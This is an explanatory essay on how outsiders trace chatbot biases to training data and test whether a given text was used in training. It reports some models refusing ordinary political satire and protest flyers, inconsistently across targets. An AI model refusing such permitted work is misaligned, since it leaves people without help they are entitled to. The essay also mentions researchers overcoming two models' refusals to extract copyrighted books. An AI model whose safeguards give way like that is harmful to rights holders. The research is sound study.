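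Many developers also sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send queries from their own software and write their own system prompt. If the chatbot's bias also appears through the API, the chatbot's prompt isn't needed to produce it. If the bias disappears, it probably comes from the chatbot's prompt, a filter or retrieval, provided that both products use the same version of the model. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, allows a cleaner test because the tester can run it with no hidden prompt or outside filter.

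A bias can also come from documents that the system looks up while answering, so retrieval needs a separate check. Czopek notes that both Grok's training and the material it retrieves probably contributed to its offensive posts. If users can turn search off, a tester can repeat the questions without it, and can ask about yesterday's news to confirm that it is off. Any bias that remains did not come from retrieved documents.

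The last check is to ask the same question in another language. A filter that blocks a list of English words will miss the same request in Korean, so a refusal that occurs only in English may come from such a filter. A system prompt usually applies in every language. If the same model with the same prompt is more favourable to a government in one language than in another, the training text in those languages becomes a more likely cause.

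None of these checks can reliably show whether a bias comes from pretraining or post-training. With an open-weight model, outsiders can sometimes compare the versions from before and after post-training, as Juzek and Ward did when they looked for the source of "delve". With a closed model, outsiders need a more indirect argument.

### Chinese state media as a cause

Waight and colleagues make the strongest such argument. They propose that governments which control the press fill the web with favourable text, and that models trained on the web pick up some of its favourable attitude. If they are right, a government can influence a foreign company's model without intending to and without any contact with the company. They support this argument with six studies, five of them about China.

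They first checked whether public training data contained such text. They took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, and close to the average among those about football and the weather.

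Some overlap is bound to occur by accident, so two assistants judged a sample of the pairs. Among pairs just above the threshold for a match, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%. The method matched 12 times as many state-coordinated documents as Chinese Wikipedia pages to the collection.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the material in place. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who was not involved in the work, suggests that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices (reported in Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Developers would need finer tools than usual to do this, because the makers of CulturaX had already removed duplicate documents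 and most of the matches share only some passages with a state article.

A public collection is only a guide to what commercial developers use. For their second study, Waight and colleagues therefore gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were distinctive of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. A separate measure of predictability indicated that the state phrases were not simply easier to guess. This suggests that the companies had not filtered out all such text. But a model can reproduce a government's phrases without favouring the government.

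### Changing the data

The third study addresses that gap, and it is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data themselves:

1. They started from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese.
2. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents. One contained scripted news, one contained other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and one contained ordinary web text without the state-coordinated documents.
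3. They saved a version of the model after every 6,400 documents and trained each version to answer questions, always with the same English examples.
4. They put 144 questions about China to each version in Chinese. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, compared each answer with that of a model that had received only the English examples, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

If the extra documents had made no difference, the judge would have picked the new model about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time. Both of the other sets also moved the answers in the government's favour, though less. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents give an idea of the size of the effect:

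| Extra training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary Chinese web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country |

Only the documents differed, so they caused the differences in the results. The comparison also shows that scripted news had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general, or of other Chinese news about the same events.

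It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and text used late in training tends to affect a model more. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to balance the articles. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they point out that nobody outside the companies knows how closely such an experiment resembles commercial training.

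### Traces in commercial models

The extra training affected Llama's answers most in Chinese. It also affected them more in Japanese, which shares characters with Chinese, than in languages such as Spanish. If commercial models picked up the slant in the same way, their answers in Chinese should also be more favourable to the Chinese government than their answers in English.

To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in English and Chinese, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, chose the one more favourable to China or its leaders. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tang gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether China is a democracy.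 In English, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition.

The comparison keeps the model and the company the same, so a rule that applies equally in every language can't explain the gap. The questions on other subjects show that GPT-3.5 isn't simply more complimentary in Chinese. In a larger version with a language model as the judge, the Chinese answers about China were more favourable in 69% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus, with two OpenAI models in between. For several models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. If the models were just more polite in Chinese, all four countries should have benefited. Friendly coverage of Russia and North Korea in Chinese media would produce the observed pattern.

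A fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, using only those that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The results were similar, so the gap doesn't depend on how researchers worded their own questions.

Post-training could still be responsible for all of this. If the Chinese speakers who rated answers for OpenAI had preferred gentle answers about China, GPT-3.5 would have learned to give them. The sixth study makes this less likely, because it covers many languages in which companies probably hire few raters. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, not including China, that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national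 language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

The models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English in countries where the press was least free. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. The trend did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so it depends on what is written in each language about its own country. A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggests that public health bodies can influence models in a similar way.

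These comparisons are relative, which leaves some room for doubt. A model may describe Turkmenistan's government more favourably in Turkmen than in English because Turkmen text flatters the government, or because English text is harsher about it. The researchers got largely the same results with Spanish and Chinese as the reference language, so the trend doesn't depend on a peculiarity of English. But foreign journalists in general may be harder on repressive governments. Censorship could also explain the difference, since a model will describe a government more favourably if the critical articles were never published. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state media control, and it would also be a cause in the training data, though a different one from the scripted articles.

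The language gap in the models' behaviour is well established, and training explains it much better than filters or instructions do. Llama is the only model in which scripted news in particular has been shown to produce a slant, because there are no versions of GPT-4o or Claude trained without such text for comparison. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that together the studies fit their explanation better than any other. I think they are right. According to Tang, they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models.

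### The same tests on current models

The researchers questioned most of the commercial models in these studies between late 2023 and early 2025. Messing, one of the seven researchers, has since led a rerun on current models. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers tended to be in its national language relative to English (a correlation of −0.89). Every current model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, despite two years of work on making models more capable and safer.

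The new models also completed far more of the phrases from state media. This does not necessarily mean that their developers used more state media, because larger models memorise more of their training data. Comparing these phrases with phrases from ordinary Chinese web text is a better test. As before, the models completed the state media phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of the nine models Messing compared, in both English and Chinese. When he looked at some of its English answers, he found stock phrases from state media, such as "whole-process people's democracy". One would expect a slant this strong in both languages if the developer had trained the model to follow the official line, but a large amount of state media in the training data might also have affected the English answers. Comparing a model's answers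 across languages is most informative when they differ, so it helps little here. Waight and colleagues point out that companies could defeat this check altogether by translating every question into English without the user seeing.

### Refusals to criticise governments

A second large study from 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, tested what ten models from six companies refuse to write. The Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole. The requests for each target included a protest flyer and a satirical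 limerick, and the Board made each request five times.

On average the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
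| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places overall, but with only ten places the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27).

The design rules out some causes. The Board reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off those services' content filters and wrote its own short system prompt, so a consumer chatbot's instructions cannot explain the refusals. It asked every question in English, so the language of the question cannot explain them either. When the Board asked DeepSeek-V3 for opinions on Chinese leaders and institutions, all 60 of its clear answers were favourable. DeepSeek's models ran on Google's servers, out of reach of any filter on DeepSeek's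 own website, so that slant must be in the weights.

The remaining possible sources are pretraining and post-training, and the Board says it can't determine the cause. The models' own explanations don't help identify it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping and sometimes added that it would not make one about any political leader, but it made all five that the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash is more useful. If Google pretrained the two on similar text, which is likely but not certain, the difference between them probably arose after pretraining.

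Taiwan doesn't fit an explanation based on law. Criticising the government is legal there, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% compared with 7.5%. A model that has learned to be careful with anything sensitive to do with China would behave like this. (The Board's figures on Taiwan for some other models contradict the rest of its results, apparently because someone swapped the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek models.)

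One request is also hard to interpret because it said there was a protest in the country concerned and then asked for a flyer. A flyer against the king can get a protester in Bangkok arrested, so a model might refuse in order to protect the people who would carry it. Models did refuse flyers more often than limericks. The Board argues that such refusals extend repressive laws to people in free countries. It sent its queries from Australia for that reason, but the network address probably gave the models no information about the user's location. Asking for a flyer for a protest *in Brisbane* against the king of Thailand would have tested the argument directly.

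Like Grok's posts, the refusals may well come from a combination of causes. A model can learn from ordinary text that Thailand punishes insults to its king, and learn in post-training not to help people break the law. Together, these would make it refuse even if nobody at the company had thought about Thailand. To check this, a tester could invent a kingdom and ask for the same limerick many times, telling the model in half of the requests that the kingdom imprisons its critics. No training text about the kingdom exists, so if the model refused more often when told about the law, that would show it was applying a general rule. If the law made no difference, the refusals about Thailand would more likely come from something the model had learned about Thailand itself.

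## Can an outsider prove that a particular text was used in training?

Chinese state media account for millions of documents in one public web collection, enough to shift a model's answers. A single novel or news article is such a small share of the training data that it will rarely have this effect. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book has to look for a fainter trace. Models tend to assign a higher probability to texts they were trained on than to similar texts they were not trained on.

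Membership inference relies on this trace. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2017) introduced the technique to machine learning, where it has mostly been a privacy problem. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the data learns that the person has the disease. Authors and publishers now hope to use the same tests as evidence against AI companies.

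Most of the tests start from the model's loss on a text, which is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A low loss means that the model predicts the text well. That alone is weak evidence that it trained on the text, because any competent model predicts a standard rental contract better than an experimental poem, regardless of which one it trained on. The tester also needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the text.

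### Comparing models trained with and without the text

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, answers this by brute force. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, call it the state of the art for tests that must raise very few false alarms. It works like this:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a large collection, so that about half of them see the text in question.
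2. Measure each reference model's loss on the text.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the text and another to the losses of those that did not.
4. Measure the target model's loss on the text. Divide the height of the "saw it" curve at that point by the height of the "did not" curve.
5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, conclude that the target trained on the text.

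Suppose the reference models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.90 on it and the others have 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.88, the likelihood ratio is about 16, which is good evidence that it was trained on the text. But training on one text among millions may lower the loss on that text much less. If the averages are 2.99 and 3.00 and the target's loss is 2.95, the ratio is about 1.2, which is almost worthless as evidence. If the effect were that small for every text, the test's AUC would be about 0.56.

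The effect does seem to be small in practice. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (another word for weights). They attacked models of several sizes, using 128 reference models each time:

| Parameters | AUC |
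|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.59 |
| 85 million | 0.70 |
| 140 million | 0.68 |
| 302 million | 0.69 |
| 489 million | 0.55 |
| 604 million | 0.65 |
| 1,018 million | 0.55 |

Each model read its training data once, as is common in large training runs, and the AUC never quite reached 0.7. But when Hayes and colleagues showed a 44-million-parameter model half of the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. A text that appears on many websites should therefore be easier to detect than one on a single page, unless the developer has removed the duplicates.

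An outsider would do worse than the attackers in this experiment, whose reference models had the same design as the target and were trained on text from the same collection. Commercial models are also far larger than the ones tested here, and the results show no steady trend with size, so we can't guess from them how well LiRA would work on commercial models.

LiRA's positive results are also less reliable than they once looked. Jebreel and Sánchez point out that earlier evaluations often used models that were overconfident about their training data, set the threshold using the target's own data, and assumed that half of the candidates were in the training data. They retested LiRA without these conditions on image classifiers and a classifier of shopping records. On one standard set of small photographs, every positive result was correct when the threshold came from the target's own data.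 When the threshold came from the reference models, and the target's training had limited overconfidence, about 91% of positive results were correct if one candidate in ten was in the training data. If one in a hundred was, the figure fell to 67% and varied widely between targets. The percentages don't carry over to language models, but someone testing a chatbot would have the same trouble choosing a threshold.

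### Methods that need only the model's text

Nobody outside OpenAI can train 128 versions of GPT-5, and most testers can't see a commercial model's probabilities either. Several recent methods therefore use only the text a model writes.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, measure how much of a document the model can reconstruct:

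1. Give the model the first half of the document and ask it to continue. Do this 50 or 100 times.
2. Compare each continuation with the real second half, and look for n-grams (runs of words) that occur in both. The coverage is the share of the real second half that lies in matching runs of at least a set length.
3. Combine the coverage scores, for example by keeping the highest.
4. If the result is above a threshold, conclude that the document was in the training data.

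If the real second half has 200 words and 30 of them lie in matching runs, the coverage is 15%. Keeping the highest score makes sense because a model rarely reproduces an unseen text closely by luck, so one close match can outweigh 49 misses. On excerpts from books, the method had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5.

Long continuations have a weakness, which is that once the model has departed from the original, everything it writes afterwards follows from its own version. SimMIA, a method that Yi and Li (2026) present in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, avoids this by asking for one word at a time:

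1. Give the model the document up to a certain word and sample the next word several times.
2. Score each sampled word by how close it is in meaning to the real one, so that "automobile" gets some credit where the document has "car".
3. Do the same again with a few texts that the model cannot have seen placed in front of the document.
4. For each word, divide the score with the added texts by the score without them, and average the results over the document.

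Unfamiliar text at the start tends to lower the scores more for documents from the training data, so a low average suggests that the model trained on the document. With ten samples per word, a 32-word excerpt takes about 620 samples.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, also sample word by word, but they use the samples to estimate the document's log probability, which a tester with grey-box access could calculate directly. Each sampled word earns a credit that depends on its similarity to the real word:

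credit = exp((similarity − 1) / τ)

The similarity is 1 for the same word, and τ controls how fast the credit falls for other words. If τ is 0.2, a word with a similarity of 0.8 earns a credit of 0.37. The average credit serves as the estimated probability of the real word, and the average of the logarithms over all the words gives an estimate L for the document. Niu and colleagues calculate L for the document alone, after texts that the model has not seen, and after texts that it probably has. They combine the results as follows:

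score = (L after unseen texts − L after seen texts) / L alone

Both teams tested their methods on commercial models with excerpts from Wikipedia. Niu and colleagues also ran SimMIA themselves. The figures are AUCs:

| Model | SimMIA, run by Yi and Li | SimMIA, run by Niu and colleagues | Word-level probability estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
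| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The two teams that ran SimMIA on Claude got very different results, although each drew 240 excerpts from the same benchmark and took ten samples per word. A test whose results vary this much between teams would be of little use in court.

### Is the test detecting the date?

The way these researchers chose their excerpts is a more serious problem. Companies don't publish their training data, so testers generally use a text's date to judge whether it was included. Yi and Li treated Wikipedia text about events added in 2015 and 2016 as known members of the training data, and text from March to September 2025 as known non-members. The two groups therefore differ in age as well as membership, so a test that detects only age will get a high score.

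N-gram coverage tends to be higher for an article about events before a model's training ended than for one about later events, even if the older article was never in the training data. A model can continue an article about an election in 2016 because thousands of other documents describe that election, but it can't do the same for an election held after its training ended.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how far a test can get without any information about membership. They built "blind" tests that never query a model. One simply looked for dates in the text, and others learned which words were more common in the known members. On eight published benchmarks, the blind tests beat the best reported results of tests that did query a model. Four of the comparisons were:

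| Benchmark | Measure | Best test that queries a model | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2022 | True cases caught at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Famous books and books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Research papers from before March 2023 and from that month | True cases caught at a 1% false positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Old books from Project Gutenberg | True cases caught at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

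N-gram coverage later scored 0.84 to 0.91 on the book benchmark. Those scores may reflect real memorisation, since the books known to be in the training data are ones that GPT-3 had memorised, but a program that counts words scores as well without querying OpenAI's models.

Matching the two groups more carefully doesn't easily solve this. In the Project Gutenberg benchmark, all the books date from 1850 to 1910. The non-members are books the site added after February 2019. By then it had changed the web links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", and this difference was enough to sort many of the books into the right group. Another team compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a tag for a conference with a March deadline.

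Hallinan and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing old versions of Wikipedia articles with recent versions of the same articles, so that the subjects matched. N-gram coverage had scored 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o on a benchmark that separated older articles from newer ones. With matched articles, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55. Some of the drop may have occurred because two versions of an article share a lot of wording, which makes them hard to separate by any method. But the age of the articles probably explains much of the original success.

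The added texts in the word-by-word methods may make the problem worse. Niu and colleagues took their "seen" texts from the older group and their "unseen" texts from the newer one, so their score may partly measure which period a document resembles. When they replaced these texts with correctly labelled ones from GitHub, a site for computer code, the AUC for Wikipedia articles on one open-weight model fell from 0.85 to 0.57. They conclude that the added texts must come from the same field as the document, but the AUC would also be expected to fall if the method depended on differences in date.

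Das and colleagues recommend testing new methods only on models whose developers split the data at random and kept one part out of training. Some open models meet this condition, but outsiders cannot make such a split for GPT-5 or Claude.

### Did OpenAI train on O'Reilly's books?

In April 2025 the AI Disclosures Project published a study of 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. The Social Science Research Council, which hosts the project, said the study "reveals" that OpenAI trained its models on non-public copyrighted content (SSRC, 2025).

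Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used a method called DE-COP, which works like a multiple-choice quiz. One language model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the tested model has to pick the original from the four versions. The tester repeats the question with the versions in all 24 possible orders, in case the model favours a particular position. If the model picks the original much more often than one time in four, it seems to recognise the wording.

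Rosenblat and colleagues compared books that OpenAI could have trained on with books published too late to be included. GPT-4o's recognition of paywalled O'Reilly text distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was relatively better at recognising O'Reilly's public samples, and the small GPT-4o Mini recognised neither kind of text. The 0.82 figure is imprecise because the study used so few books. Rosenblat and colleagues accept that recognition alone does not prove that a model was trained on a text.

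Here too, the texts known to be outside the training data are newer. A model with a lot of information about a programming tool may favour the original wording of a book about it over a paraphrase, even if it was not trained on the book, and it will have less information about tools that appeared after its training. GPT-4o Mini's failure counts somewhat against this explanation, because its training data, like GPT-4o's, runs to late 2023. But a smaller model may be worse at distinguishing original wording from a paraphrase.

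Hallinan and colleagues report that DE-COP had an AUC of 0.50 for GPT-4o on Wikipedia articles separated by date. A difference in age therefore doesn't automatically raise its score, but DE-COP also failed to detect the older articles, which GPT-4o very probably trained on. The method did much better on books, with an AUC of about 0.84 for two versions of GPT-3.5, but a blind test scores 0.91 on the same benchmark.

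The O'Reilly study is therefore some evidence that paywalled text reached GPT-4o, but the announcement claimed much more than the study supports. The study also can't show how the text got there, because pirated copies and long quotations on other sites would have the same effect on the model as a copy taken from O'Reilly's own platform.

### Why the false positive rate is out of reach

One might hope that better methods and larger samples will eventually settle such cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that they can't, however good the methods become. To convince a judge, an author has to show that her test would probably not have accused the company if it had left her book out. That is the test's false positive rate:

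false positive rate = P(test says yes | the company trained the model without the book)

To measure the test's false positive rate, somebody would have to train the model again without the book, preferably many times, and count how often the test still indicates that the book was used. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and couldn't pay for the training anyway.

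Researchers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by measuring how often it flags other texts that the company can't have used. That rate can differ from the rate for the text in question, even if all the texts have the same date. Zhang and colleagues imagine a book that is never in the training data but that the model happens to predict well in half of all training runs. If the model predicts all the other texts poorly in every run, the measured false positive rate is zero, while the true rate for this book is 50%.

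Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of training reduces the difference in age, but it doesn't show whether older texts were used. A model is more likely to have memorised those, because there has been more time for copies to spread online. If a company last collected a newspaper's articles a year before the official cutoff, the test would also examine only articles that the company never had. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include some material from after the cutoff, so even texts published after that date may have been used in training.

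A high score doesn't prove that the text was used in training, but it could be a good reason to ask a court to make the company disclose its data. An outsider can't calculate a chance of a false accusation, such as 1%, that the company's lawyers could not reasonably dispute.

### Comparing a text with its own drafts

Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed a way around the problem in *LLM Dataset Inference*. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, an author would test whether the model predicts her published text better than versions she kept private, such as earlier drafts. The drafts have the same author, subject and period, but the company can't have trained on them, so better prediction of the published text would suggest that the model was trained on it.

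Dataset inference tests whether a whole collection of texts was used in training, so it can combine weak evidence from many texts. Suppose a newspaper has 1,000 articles, each with an unpublished draft, and a model gives the published version a lower loss in 550 of the pairs. A lower loss on one published article is almost no evidence that the model was trained on it. But if each version were equally likely to have the lower loss, the published version would have it in 550 or more pairs less than one time in a thousand.

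That condition is hard to meet, because an editor has usually improved the final version and a model may find polished prose easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book could just as well have been "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A company then trains a model on Wikipedia but leaves out every line of the novels. The model will still predict the real book better than the Leo Osborne version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter, and the test would falsely indicate that the company had trained on the novels.

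Some of the writers who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence, and those summaries have the same weakness. The objection matters less for obscure texts. If nobody has ever quoted or reviewed a report, its publication can have had little effect on the rest of the web, so a model's preference for the published wording over an equally polished draft would be much harder to explain unless the model was trained on the report.

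### Making a random choice before publication

Zhang and colleagues' own solution keeps the comparison with alternatives but makes sure that the choice between them is random and has no effect on what anyone else writes. The publisher puts a canary into the text, which is a random string such as a nine-digit number. It can sit in the hidden code of a web page, where a program that collects training data will find it but readers will not. The procedure is as follows:

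1. Before publication, draw one string at random from N possibilities and keep a record of the draw.
2. Publish the text with that string in it.
3. When a new model comes out, measure how probable it finds each of the N strings in that position, and rank them.
4. Conclude that the model trained on the text if the true string is among the top k, where k is a number chosen in advance.

The false positive rate then has a simple limit:

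false positive rate ≤ k / N

A model that has not learned from the page may still rank some of the strings oddly high, but no more than k of them can be in its top k. The publisher drew the true string at random from the N candidates, and the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that the true string is in the top k is at most k/N. This bound holds for any such model, so nobody has to know how the company trained its model or to train another one for comparison.

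With 1,000 possible strings, a model that never saw the page will rank the true one first at most one time in 1,000, and in the top ten at most one time in 100. If a model trained on the page would rank the true string first 30% of the time, a first-place ranking has a likelihood ratio of at least 300. None of the tests on ordinary text can guarantee this kind of limit on false positives.

A publisher can also combine results from many pages, each with its own randomly drawn string. Suppose the true string ranks in the top half on 18 of 20 pages. No single page is convincing, but a model that had seen none of them would do this well only about one time in 5,000.

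The test limits false positives, but it doesn't limit how often a company that did use the text goes undetected. A model may not memorise a meaningless string that appears once in its training data, and a developer who keeps only the visible text of web pages will discard hidden canaries, so a negative result is weak evidence that the text wasn't used. Step 3 is easiest with grey-box access. A tester with only black-box access could give the model the text just before the string, generate many continuations, and rank the strings by how often they appear. The k/N limit still holds as long as ties don't count in the publisher's favour, but the test will miss more true cases.

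A positive result shows only that the model learned from the page or from a copy of it. If another site has mirrored the page, including the hidden canary, the result doesn't show which version the model learned from.

### Watermarks and shuffled datasets

A watermark spreads the random choice across the whole text. A program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the text using green words slightly more often, though not enough for readers to notice. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to use green words slightly more often, and the text's owner can check for this by counting them in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected this effect when only 5% of the training text had a watermark.

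Suppose half of the vocabulary is green and the owner collects 1,000 words from the model. By chance, about 500 should be green. If 560 are, and we treat the words as independent, the probability of a count that high is about one in 12,000. The owner can check this calculation by recounting the green words with 999 keys she never used. The real key then serves as the canary, and the k/N limit applies to its rank.

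The drawback is that a program has to choose some of the words. A company that publishes product descriptions may not mind this, but most novelists would.

Some datasets contain a random choice that nobody planned as a test, such as the order of a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this order to detect whether a model trained on the benchmark. If the benchmark's creators listed the questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. The tester measures the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders. If the published order beats all of 999 random ones, the chance of a false positive is at most one in 1,000.

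This method works after the fact and without the developer's cooperation, but it requires grey-box access, despite the paper's title. The published order of the questions also has to be arbitrary. If they run from easy to hard, or related ones are grouped together, a model may assign the published order a higher probability simply because it makes more sense.

A novel's chapters are in a meaningful order, and it is too late to add a canary or a watermark once the book is on sale. For such a book, the only remaining method that Zhang and colleagues consider sound is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

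## What does it prove when a model repeats a text word for word?

Most membership tests look for a small difference in how well a model predicts a text. Word-for-word repetition is stronger evidence, because the chance of it happening by luck shrinks with every word. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but knows enough English to give each correct next word a probability of 0.25. Its chance of producing 50 correct words in a row is:

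0.25⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³⁰

If a tester made a billion attempts at each of a million such passages, the chance of even one success would still be about one in 10¹⁵. This matters because testers often make many attempts and report the ones that work.

The 0.25 is only an assumption, and the result also depends on how testers run the model. Many make it choose its most probable word at every step. The chance of a long match then depends on how often that word would match a text the model had not seen. If it matched half the time, the chance of 50 matches in a row would be about one in 10¹⁵, and of 100 in a row about one in 10³⁰.

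### When repetition proves little

The calculation fails if the words are easy to guess. Licence notices, prayers and contract clauses are often predictable because a model has seen the same wording in thousands of other documents. Repeating a standard clause shows that the model learned it, but not that it learned it from any particular contract.

Repeating a passage that is already in the prompt is no evidence either, since the model can copy it. A tester who pastes in half of an article should check that the other half doesn't quote the first.

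Retrieval has the same effect, and the user may not see it happen. Gemini, for example, can collect information from the web as it answers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over Gemini's use of its articles in 2023 and 2024, and alleges that Google also trained its models on them. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that Gemini had presumably used the articles to answer questions, but that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on them. He therefore recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training.

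### How much of a book can a model repeat?

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only a few words from the start of a book and had it continue, often hundreds of times. Two of the models refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals.

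A model that recites a long book will make small mistakes, so demanding a perfect copy would miss nearly everything. But if testers counted every short phrase that appears in both texts, they would include coincidences. Ahmed and colleagues' measure, near-verbatim recall, avoids both problems:

1. Find the runs of words that occur in both the output and the book, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
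3. Join the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

Suppose a model repeats 70 words of a 1,000-word story, changes the next five, repeats the 60 after that, and much later repeats another 80. The first two runs join into one run of 130 matching words. The run of 80 is too short to count, so the recall is 13%.

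These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest run, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorise, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. The models are also old now, and a company can change its safeguards at any time. In December 2025, 90 days after warning the companies, the researchers found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

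Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. The exceptions include *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*; Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated at least 94% of each. But a low percentage can still be very good evidence. Grok 3 repeated only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's longest run from Harry Potter was 821 words, far more than luck could explain.

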